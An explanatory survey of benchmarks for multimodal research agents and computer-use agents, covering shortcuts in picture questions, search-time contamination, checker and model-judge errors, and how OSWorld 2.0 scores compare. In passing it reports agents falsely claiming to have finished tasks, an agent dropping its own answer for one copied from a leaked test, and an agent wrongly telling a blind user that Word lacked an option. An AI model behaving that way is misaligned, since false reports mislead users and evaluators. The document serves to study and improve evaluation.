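In *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these shortcuts help. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions with their pictures, both with and without search. They also tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a text-only agent, with a written caption in place of each picture. The questions came from two older tests, MMSearch and BrowseComp-VL, and from VDR-Bench, which they wrote to prevent the shortcuts.

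| Agent and what it had | MMSearch | BrowseComp-VL | VDR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, picture only | 39.8% | 43.1% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, picture, text search and reverse image search | 69.6% | 52.9% | 10.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, caption only | 14.6% | 29.4% | 4.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, caption and text search | 45.0% | 44.4% | 7.5% |

On BrowseComp-VL, search added less than ten points to the score Gemini 2.5 Pro got from the picture and its own memory. The text-only agent scored 44.4% by reading captions from a larger vision model instead of seeing the pictures. These captions may have named the person or building shown, so the pictures did contribute something, but a single description was enough for the questions the agent answered correctly.

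On MMSearch, the small model Qwen3-VL-30B scored 40.9% with text search and 66.7% when it could also run a reverse image search on the whole picture. According to Zeng and colleagues, such searches often return a nearly identical picture with a title that identifies it.

### Repairing one question

Suppose a test writer starts with a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. In this invented example, each new version closes one shortcut.

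| Version | Picture and question | Remaining shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Eiffel Tower. "Whose company built this Paris tower for the 1889 world's fair?" | The words identify the tower |
| 2 | The same photograph. "Whose company built this tower?" | The model recognises the tower and remembers the answer |
| 3 | A photograph of Northdale's water tower from a local website. "Whose company built this tower?" | A reverse image search finds the same photograph with its title |
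| 4 | A new photograph of a busy street, with the water tower in the background. "Whose company built the tower behind the bus stop?" | After one good crop, the rest is text search |
| 5 | The same street. "A photograph of this tower's opening shows a brewery's sign. In what year did that brewery close?" | A caption may name the brewery |

To answer version 5, the agent has to identify the tower, find a second picture (the photograph of the opening), read the sign and look up the brewery. The agent is unlikely to guess the answer because it is a year. If the question asked whether the sign was to the left or right of the tower, an agent could guess correctly half the time.

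The repairs can also make the question unfair. For example, there may be two photographs of the opening, or the sign may be too blurred to read. Someone other than the writer should solve the question from scratch. The writer should also test a strong model on it without tools, without the picture, with a caption instead of the picture, and with only one reverse image search followed by text search. If the model keeps answering correctly in any one of these conditions, a shortcut probably remains.

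Comparing agents' scores with different sets of tools gives better evidence that a question needs visual reasoning than a low score with all the tools available. A low score can also mean that the question is ambiguous or has a wrong reference answer.

### Early tests and their weaknesses

*MMSearch* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is designed mainly to prevent models from answering from memory. Only 171 of its 300 questions include a picture. Some questions concern news from May to August 2024, which was too recent for the tested models to know. The others concern rare facts that leading models couldn't supply. The final answer counts for 75% of the score, choosing a useful page and summarising a page for 10% each, and writing a good search query for 5%.

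This protection didn't last. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, answered 39.8% of the questions in Zeng and colleagues' test without searching. Jiang and colleagues expected this problem and planned to replace their news questions as newer models were trained on that news.

BrowseComp-VL (2025) has 399 questions that Geng and colleagues adapted from text questions, so an agent can still do most of the search in text. Huang and colleagues, who developed on-policy data evolution, report that GPT-5 scores 42.9% without tools and 57.6% with them.

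MM-BrowseComp, also from 2025, has 224 questions with pictures. The evidence is in these pictures and in images and videos that the agent must find while browsing. The benchmark also has checklists of the key reasoning steps in a solution, which Wu and colleagues describe in their paper on VisSearch-Bench. For the brewery question, a checklist might require the agent to identify the tower, find the opening photograph and read the sign. An agent that guessed the right year would fail the checklist.

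A checklist can also penalise a sound solution that takes a different route, such as finding the brewery's name in a newspaper report. In Huang and colleagues' table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3% on MM-BrowseComp without tools and 13.8% with them. Without the checklist results, it's unclear how many of the correct answers relied on evidence the agent had found.

### Small visual clues

*MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures that a direct image search wouldn't find. Its 311 questions use still frames from videos and figures from research papers. The clues are small details, such as tiny lettering, a variation in a sports uniform or the graphics on a broadcast. Many questions ask about something outside the picture, such as a person off screen or the next goal in a match.

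The question writers tried the questions on at least two commercial models without search, to check whether the models could answer from memory. If a model could answer a question, the writers blurred part of the picture or reworded the question, and discarded the question if it was still too easy. Some questions still became answerable without search as newer models recognised more of the pictures.

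The results below are from 2025. The people had a browser and up to 20 minutes per question.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 22.8% |
| o3, no search | 15.1% |
| o3, results of an image search | 19.3% |
| o3, text search | 37.0% |
| o3, text and image search | 36.0% |

Adding image search to text search made no overall difference. The model o3 often read words in the question's picture and typed them into a text search. In eight of the ten runs that the researchers checked for this, it used only text search. The model had the picture in every condition, so the results don't show how many questions an agent could answer without it.

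When it received image search results, o3 correctly answered 23 of the easier questions, but it failed the same 23 when it could choose its own tools. In nine of the ten failures that the researchers examined, it hadn't tried an image search. The score therefore depends on the model's choice of tools as well as its ability to read a picture.

### Cropping and searching again

The annotators of VDR-Bench started from pictures instead of text. They cropped an object from a crowded photograph, ran a reverse image search on the crop and checked the name it returned. They rejected names that a search with the whole picture would easily find.

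A model then wrote questions about the object, and a program extended them with related facts, such as the headquarters city of a company whose logo appears in the picture. People checked the questions and removed those that an agent could answer from text or memory. The finished test has 2,000 questions.

Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2025 without search and with the ability to search using crops and text. In a third test, they also pushed the models to crop, search and check repeatedly before answering.

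| Model | No search | Crop and text search | With repeated cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 16.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.8% | 21.2% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 19.2% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 13.2% | 20.6% |

Repeated cropping nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so part of its earlier weakness came from how it used the tools. On a smaller set of questions, its searches found the people, objects or places needed for the answer 32% of the time, up from 13%.

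VDR-Bench makes the initial identification much harder, but most of its later steps involve facts the agent can find in text. Its questions are therefore closer to version 4 of the tower question than to version 5.

### Visual evidence during the search

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *VisBrowse-Bench*. Each of their 169 questions requires at least three hops and two pieces of visual evidence, some of which the agent must find during the search. Two experts solved each question independently, and the researchers rewrote or removed any on which the experts disagreed.

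| Model | No tools | Text search and page reading | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.2% | 42.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.7% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0% | 23.7% | 18.3% |

Kimi K2.5's results fit the design well, since text search barely raised its score and image tools almost doubled it. Claude Opus 4.6, however, answered 42.6% of the questions with tools that returned only text, and image tools added about eight correct answers. Many questions may therefore still be answerable from text or memory, at least for a model with broad knowledge.

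One of the test's examples shows how this can happen. The question comes with a poster for *Iron Man* and asks about a 2023 film starring the person at the top right. The agent must say who played the character dressed in black in a lakeside conversation at Princeton. Before its first search, Claude Opus 4.6 had identified Robert Downey Jr. and his film *Oppenheimer*, and had named both actors in the conversation, Cillian Murphy and Tom Conti.

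Only the clothing remained to check, and a guess between two actors would be right half the time. A less famous film would have made the question harder to answer from memory. The question could also have asked for a detail with many possible answers, so that a guess would rarely be right.

### Evidence that some agents cannot open

Tests based on public web pages and images allow fairer comparisons, because any harness with ordinary search tools can use them. Zhang and colleagues chose public evidence for VisBrowse-Bench, and *BrowseComp-V³* also uses it. *BrowseComp-V³* argues that MMSearch-Plus and MM-BrowseComp often depend on videos or special files that an agent can't reach with the usual tools. But public images often have captions, and popular ones may be in a model's training data.

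Videos and unusual files are worth including in test questions because real research involves them. Fewer people may also have described a passing detail in a video, so the agent is less likely to find it in text. However, a low score may only mean that the harness couldn't open the files.

Suppose the brewery's sign appears only in a newsreel of the tower's opening. An agent that can play the newsreel may answer correctly, but one without a video tool can't, so comparing their scores doesn't show which model reads signs better.

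A test can separate these abilities by also giving the agent the evidence directly, as Video-BrowseComp did with the right video. VideoDR supplies the video in every task. A test that depends on special files could supply those files directly and list the file types a harness must support.

### Scoring reports with images

The tests above grade a short answer, whereas *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) grades a full report with citations. It has 140 tasks in 19 fields, and each task includes one or more images. Forty are everyday tasks with material such as photographs and screenshots, and 100 are research tasks with charts, tables and diagrams. The current version of the paper covers 28 systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main judge.

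The overall score combines separate scores for writing, citations and the images in the report:

```text
Overall   = 0.2 × Writing + 0.5 × Citations + 0.3 × Images
Citations = 100 × (0.4 × v + 0.6 × t)
```

The writing score covers readability, insight, coherence and structure. It combines the judge's ratings with fixed formulas that use features of the text.

To calculate the citation score, software pairs each claim with its cited URL and retrieves the page. The judge then checks whether the page supports the claim. The score, *t*, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the consistency, coverage and accuracy of the citations and the variety of sources.

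The value *v* is 1 if the report uses the task's images correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The person who wrote the task lists the important facts in the images, such as names, numbers and axis labels. The judge compares the report with this list and rates it from 0 to 10. A rating of at least 6 passes.

For the image score, the judge checks whether the pictures the agent puts in its report match the statements about them and, where relevant, whether the report gives their data correctly. A report with no pictures to score gets an image score of zero, even if its text is accurate.

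Suppose an agent writes a report on leakage in Northdale and scores 90 for writing, 0.5 for *t* and 40 for images. If it reads the chart's 14.2% correctly, its citation score is 70 and its overall score is 65. If it misreads the figure as 12.4% and fails the image check, its citation score drops to 30 and its overall score to 45, assuming the other scores stay the same. The report still scores 90 for writing, and a reader who doesn't check the chart may not notice the error.

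The published results show the same separation between prose and evidence.

| System | Overall | Insight | Image check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.6 | 87.6 | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.7 | 87.8 | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 76.4 | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 36.0 | 85.7 | 17.1% |
| Qwen 3 VL 235B | 35.1 | 86.5 | 43.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the sixth-highest overall score, even though it was tested as a text-only model without web search. Its insight score was slightly higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best overall score but failed the image check in about two thirds of tasks. Qwen's vision model passed the image check far more often than its text-only counterpart but scored slightly lower overall, partly because its citations were worse. Developers who look only at the overall score would miss these differences.

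Small score gaps may not reflect real differences between systems. When Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly checked the same reports written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of its pass-or-fail decisions agreed 73.3% of the time on average. On another set of reports, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.2 as the judge lowered the average writing score from 61.9 to 45.8. The scores for the images in a report were much more stable.

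### Answers that leak

An agent with web access may find a copy of the test, including the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call this search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, they tested three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, and on two other tests of knowledge and reasoning.

For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, the agent dropped its own answer and used the one from the copy. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. That drop would change a score on the whole test by less than a point, but the leading systems are sometimes only a point or two apart.

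The problem can be worse for older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions. They distinguish search results that point to a copy of the test, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that also give the answer. They found that web pages gave the answers to nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam.

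Neither paper measures leaks in the picture tests described here, so the size of the problem is unknown. Reverse image search could make it worse, because if a test's makers put its pictures online, searching with one of them might lead straight to the question and answer.

Blocking sites that host test datasets helps, but copies and discussions of the tests also appear elsewhere. Han and colleagues found that limiting searches to pages older than the test lowered scores on two of their three tests. Test makers can keep some questions private, and developers can publish their agents' search records so that others can look for leaks.

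Blocking websites doesn't help if the answers are already in the model. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found that some base models, which have not yet had their final training, could reproduce complete questions and answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed.

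Even if a test has not leaked, a model may be able to answer its questions from training data. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model answered 44.5% of the original BrowseComp questions without tools when it had four attempts at each. The 335 questions in LiveBrowseComp depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days, and every model scored below 2% on them without tools. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on these questions than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both tests. Makers of picture tests could use new photographs in the same way, but would have to keep replacing them.

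### Scores for current models

Few of these papers test recent models. The newest commercial models scored on MMSearch, BrowseComp-VL, MM-BrowseComp, MMSearch-Plus and VDR-Bench are from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. VisBrowse-Bench tests models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and MMDeepResearch-Bench tests models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. None of the papers reports scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

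This is a gap in measurement, and the old scores are no reason to think that current models would fail. On *BrowseComp-V³*, newer models did much better both with and without tools. New runs of the older tests should therefore also test models without tools, because improvements that come from memory could otherwise be mistaken for improvements in visual research.

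## Scoring whether a web task was done

Most image research tests end in a short answer that is easy to compare with the correct one. A web task may end in a sorted list, an edited file or a submitted form, which is harder to judge. A checker is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent did what the user asked. It can mistakenly count a failed attempt as a success (a false pass) or a successful attempt as a failure (a false fail).

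### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What it examines | Typical false fail | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The text of the agent's answer | A correct answer in another form | A lucky guess |
| Page or machine state | A web address, page element, file or setting | A valid solution that the test's writers didn't foresee | A result that meets the checked conditions but not the request |
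| Model judge | Usually screenshots and a list of actions | A success that the screenshots don't show clearly | An agent's untrue claim that it finished |
| Person | The same record, or the result itself | A strict reading of a vague instruction | A small mistake in a long run |

State checkers are common in computer-use tests because they cost little to run and are consistent. When Epoch AI reviewed the original OSWorld, it found that the checkers sometimes reject correct work and sometimes accept incorrect work. One task asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The checker also requires noon on both days, which the instruction doesn't mention, so an agent that leaves another time in place fails. Another task asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet shown at 260%. The checker accepts any lower zoom level, even an impractical 10%.

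Writers of state checkers have to foresee every valid result, which is difficult even for simple tasks. In the OSWorld task about double line spacing, the agent might also change the blank line between the two paragraphs or might leave it as it was. XLANG Lab decided that both results should pass. It had also marked a task in the code editor VS Code as impossible because the built-in settings didn't allow it, but agents could do it by installing an extension.

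A model judge can accept solutions that nobody foresaw, but it makes mistakes, and its verdict depends on the evidence it receives. Researchers usually measure automatic checkers against human judges, who are slow and expensive and don't always agree with one another.

### An audit of recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had produced a valid solution, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

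OSWorld tests agents on desktop tasks, and WorkArena tests them on the business software ServiceNow. WebArena has tasks on a few simulated websites, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that require looking at images. AssistantBench contains questions that agents answer using the open web.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Valid solutions rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
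| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The errors differ by type of checker. WebArena, which compares text, failed an agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts. AssistantBench's problems came from the live web. In one run, the search engine DuckDuckGo returned an error and Google then showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data.

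The samples for each benchmark are small. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 12%. The OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, the version XLANG Lab repaired, so errors remained even after the repairs.

The overall figure also depends on who judges the runs. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, without seeing the models' labels. On those 104 runs, labellers considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. Dong and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote and give a final figure of 15.3%, with a range of 10.4% to 22.0%.

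Without screenshots, GPT-5.5's verdict changed on 12 runs and Claude's on 13. GPT-5.5 found eight rejected solutions instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten. Outsiders therefore have little chance of finding the checker's mistakes if a developer publishes only a list of clicks and a final score.

### Why the agents really failed

The other 122 runs were genuine failures. Dong and colleagues classified each by the earliest error that made it fail.

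| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action without noticing that nothing changed | 36 | 29.5% |
| Kept replanning without finding a workable alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Broke a requirement in the instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
| All execution and grounding errors | 17 | 13.9% |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Planned around a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Skipped a check or checked wrongly | 4 | 3.3% |
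| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Better grounding would not have helped, because the agent could already click the button. Only nine of the 122 failures came from choosing the wrong place or control on the screen.

These shares are less certain than the verdicts. The two models agreed on the verdict for 92.7% of runs, but their agreement on causes was only moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

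Dong and colleagues suggest that software could detect the most common failure with a simple check for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. The check would sometimes wrongly flag an agent that was waiting for a page to load, and they have not tested its accuracy.

### Correcting a reported score

Suppose an agent's reported score is 80% on a 100-task test, and the audit's rates apply to its 20 failures. About 2.1 of those failures would be valid solutions and become successes, and about 0.9 would come from broken tasks, which drop out of the test.

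```text
valid solutions  = 20 × 16/150 = 2.13
broken tasks     = 20 × 7/150  = 0.93
corrected score  = (80 + 2.13) / (100 − 0.93) = 82.9%
```

This correction can only raise the score, because Dong and colleagues did not examine recorded successes. If 5% of the 80 successes were false passes, four would become failures and the corrected score would be 78.9%.

In earlier work, automatic checkers often passed runs that had failed. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic checkers with human verdicts on runs from five web benchmarks. People accepted only 83.8% of the runs that the benchmarks' own rules had passed, so about one pass in six was wrong. The share of wrong passes would probably be smaller for an agent that usually succeeds, because it has fewer failed runs to pass by mistake.

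The rules also rejected many good runs, enough to change the order of the models on WebArena.

| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Human graders scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but rule-based scoring put it four points lower. Adding the same correction to every model's score would not correct the ranking.

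The audit's rates may not transfer to newer agents either. Its web runs came from a collection published in 2025, and stronger agents fail for different reasons. If three tasks in a test of 100 have checkers that reject every valid solution, those tasks account for 6% of the failures of an agent that fails 50 tasks, but 30% of the failures of one that fails ten. A stronger agent may also find more solutions that the checker's writers didn't foresee. The rates could also fall, since developers repair known faults and some agents can work around a broken page. Finding out requires checking a sample of the new agent's runs, including successes.

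### Testing on live websites

Tasks based on real websites can go out of date quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. One OSWorld task required exporting results from speedtest.net with a button that the site later removed.

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to test agents on the live web. It has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. Of these tasks, 191 come from Mind2Web, some of them rewritten, and 75 are new. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection against bots, and plan to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty. Replacing tasks keeps the test usable, but scores from different years may be based on slightly different sets of tasks.

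Xue and colleagues also wanted tasks that an agent can't complete through a search engine. Developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older live test. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google and opened a result but did nothing else on the site. It completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

At least two people graded every run by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed about 30%, although some of their developers had reported far higher scores on WebVoyager.

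Scores have since risen sharply. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists Hark, an agent from a company of the same name, at 97.7% in August 2026, again with people as graders. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, a page where developers can submit agents for human grading, lists Yutori's own Navigator next at 97.3%, one task behind. The third agent, which uses GPT-5.4, scores 57.3%. The test can no longer separate the two leaders, and the large gap below them probably reflects which developers submit their agents more than what most current models can do.

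### How well model judges agree with people

Human grading is too slow for routine use, so Xue and colleagues also built a model judge called WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, rates how relevant each screenshot is, and keeps the most relevant ones. It then uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions to decide whether the task was done.

WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final message, because agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. WebVoyager's judge does receive it, which leads to many false passes and may partly explain the high scores on that test. OSU NLP Group, which runs the Online-Mind2Web leaderboards, tells developers to submit only the actions their agent took. It has separate leaderboards for results scored by people and results scored by WebJudge.

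WebJudge, using OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. A judge that saw only the last screenshot agreed on 79.5%, and did worse on Operator's runs, which often had more than 100 screenshots. The choice of model also affected the scores.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
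| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% |

GPT-4o scored all four agents too high. With o4-mini, WebJudge's score was nearly correct for Operator but nine points too low for Claude, which more than doubled the apparent gap between the two agents.

A judge can estimate an agent's overall success rate accurately while getting many individual runs wrong. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a similar judge, based on Qwen3.5-27B, on 150 runs that people had labelled. It made seven false passes and 14 false fails. Because these errors partly cancel out, the success rate it measured was only 4.7 percentage points below the human figure. If a developer uses the judge to choose example runs for training, each false pass trains the agent on a failed run.

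*WebRetriever* (2026) reports that a newer judge, NavEval, agreed with people on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web runs by three agents, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. Besides screenshots, NavEval uses the requests that a page sends to its server. In the pump shop, for example, such a request would show whether the agent applied the "at least 50 litres" filter, even if the filter panel had closed before the next screenshot. NavEval also runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the requests may not explain the whole improvement.

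Agreement rates also need a baseline. The three agents in that comparison succeed only about 30% of the time, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people on about 70% of runs. For an agent like Hark, a judge that marked every run as a success would agree on nearly 98%. A high agreement rate is therefore more informative when reported with the judge's false passes and false fails.

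### Faulty tasks and missing screens in OSWorld

When Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, one author examined all 361 tasks that researchers usually run, and a second checked a random sample. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In some, the stored answer was wrong. In another, the user asks why Chrome always opens an unwanted website and what to do about it. The checker tests whether the agent changed the settings, although the user only asked for advice.

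Ambiguous instructions were also common. One task was to align text boxes on three slides, which could mean moving the boxes or aligning the text inside them. The two reviewers disagreed about how clear the instruction was. Even an agent that knows the software perfectly can fail such a task by choosing a reasonable interpretation other than the expected one.

Epoch AI also found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. For example, if the task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, an agent can write a few lines of code instead of using the spreadsheet program as a person would. A higher score on OSWorld may therefore reflect better coding rather than better use of the graphical interface.

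The test has also kept changing since the July 2025 repairs. XLANG Lab has revised about another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. For example, one checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

Epoch AI wrote the review when the best scores were near 70%. The faults matter more now that the best scores are around 90%. If about one task in ten is faulty, the remaining failures may be due as much to the test as to the agents. An agent can still score above 90%, because it can pass a faulty task if the checker is too lax or if the agent guesses what the task's writers intended.

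### Why OSWorld 2.0 scores cannot simply be ranked

The June and August 2026 releases of OSWorld 2.0 have different tasks and grading. Claude Opus 5's published scores vary considerably with the test conditions.

| Published by | Conditions | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | Release not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI | August release, offline tasks only | 70.2% | Not reported |
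| Anthropic, at Opus 5's launch | Earlier task files | 70.6% | Not listed |
| Anthropic, with Fable 5.1 | August release with further fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Snorkel AI, higher entry | Release not stated | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The same model's partial scores differ by more than nine points, and its completion rates differ by almost 13. Snorkel AI labels both of its entries as maximum effort with several actions per step, so neither setting explains why they differ.

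Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that scores vary with test conditions. Anthropic used the August release with later fixes by XLANG Lab, and added fixes to the set-up and grading that it had reported to the lab. When it reran its older models under these conditions, Opus 5's partial score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and Fable 5's rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, which is 5.3 points above GPT-6 Astra's published score, a lead about as large as the older models' gains from the change in conditions.

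Some of these fixes probably corrected real errors, so the newer scores may be more accurate. Anthropic says the newer scores are not directly comparable with results on earlier releases. Its own models can still be compared with each other, and Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on the offline tasks that OpenAI used and about 63% on the full test, so the offline tasks may be slightly easier. For Opus 5, OpenAI used XLANG Lab's result on the same offline tasks. GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5 by 2.4 points on these tasks, which is a fairer comparison than the one with Fable 5.1.

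The companies also report their runs differently. Anthropic averages five runs. According to Steel.dev, Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon, which tends to give a higher figure than an average. OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning effort. Anthropic's safeguards stopped Fable 5.1 on some tasks, which the company scored as zero, so the overall score reflects the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

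The choice of model judge matters less for the partial score than for binary completion. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges determine 11.53% of the total score, and programs determine the rest. A harsh judge can therefore lower the partial score by at most 11.5 points. But for binary completion, one wrong verdict can cause a finished task to be scored as unfinished. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as its judge, and other companies may have used different models.

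Even under the same conditions, completion rates and partial scores can give different rankings. In Snorkel AI's table, Opus 5 completed 36.9% of tasks at high effort and 33.3% at extra-high effort, but its partial score rose from 68.9% to 73.1%. A user who needs finished work would prefer high effort, while one who plans to correct the result might prefer extra-high. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* shows only partial scores. According to Yutori, the official leaderboard had not changed between 25 June and early September, so outsiders have had to assemble rankings from company announcements.

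### Time, cost and repeatability

Most leaderboards show whether an agent finished a task but not how long it took. Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and it took up to 44 minutes on some difficult tasks. *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, described earlier, is one of the few tests that focus on speed.

Some tasks also have a deadline within the page, such as a link that disappears after a countdown. For these, Dong and colleagues propose a score based on how many chances the agent had left when it acted:

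```text
slack = (R − r + 1) / R
```

R is the number of rounds in which the agent could still act, and r is the round in which it did. If a link stays on the screen for five rounds and the agent clicks it in the second, its slack is 4/5, or 0.8. If the agent misses the link, the slack is zero. Slack doesn't depend on the computer's speed, so they recommend measuring time in seconds as well.

Dong and colleagues also recommend reporting the cost per verified success, which adds the cost of checking to the cost per completed task, a measure calculated earlier for OSWorld 2.0. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives the running costs for Online-Mind2Web, from which the cost per recorded success can be calculated.

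| Model and harness | Score | Total cost | Cost per recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 | $1.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct | 36.7% | $246 | $2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 | $13.14 |

Switching Claude's harness from SeeAct to Browser-Use added ten successes and more than $1,300 in reported costs. The exact costs are uncertain because, according to the leaderboard's page *Online Mind2Web*, some models' costs had been counted twice and not yet corrected as of October 2026. But even if the Browser-Use figure is double the true cost and the SeeAct figure is right, each success with Browser-Use still cost about three times as much as one with SeeAct.

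Paying a person $20 an hour to spend three minutes checking each attempt would add $300 and raise the cost per success for Claude in SeeAct from $2.24 to $4.96.

An average score also doesn't show how consistently an agent completes the same task. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks, and another has an independent 80% chance on every attempt at any task. Both average 80%, but over five attempts at each task, the first succeeds every time on 80 tasks and the second on only about 33. The first is more useful for producing a weekly report, if that is one of its 80 tasks, while the second is worth retrying after a failure. Publishing each task's results over several runs would distinguish the two, but each of the 22 entries on the Princeton-hosted leaderboard comes from a single run.

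### Usefulness to particular people

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a fixed starting point, but people often phrase requests loosely and start from whatever is on their screen. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight blind people used agents in everyday life. Agents might be especially useful to blind people, because screen readers present a page piece by piece and many programs rely on visual layout.

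The researchers built OLLA, an interface that lets a screen-reader user give an agent commands and follow its actions. Over three weeks, the participants gave the agent 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, mostly for office work. GPT-5 carried out the commands, and the researchers later repeated the commands with four other models. Four people graded the results.

| Model | Completed |
|---|---|
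| GPT-5 | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude could be due to chance. The conditions also differed, because the repeated runs started from freshly opened programs while GPT-5 worked in the participants' own sessions. All these models are older than the current leaders, so the study doesn't show how well a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra would do.

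Agents did well when the command matched a visible control, such as font size, but often failed when the control was behind another menu. For example, they could set narrow margins in Word but not custom ones, which require opening another window. In one case, the agent told the user that Word had no such option. A blind user might have to search the menus to discover this mistake, which a sighted user could see by looking at the screen.

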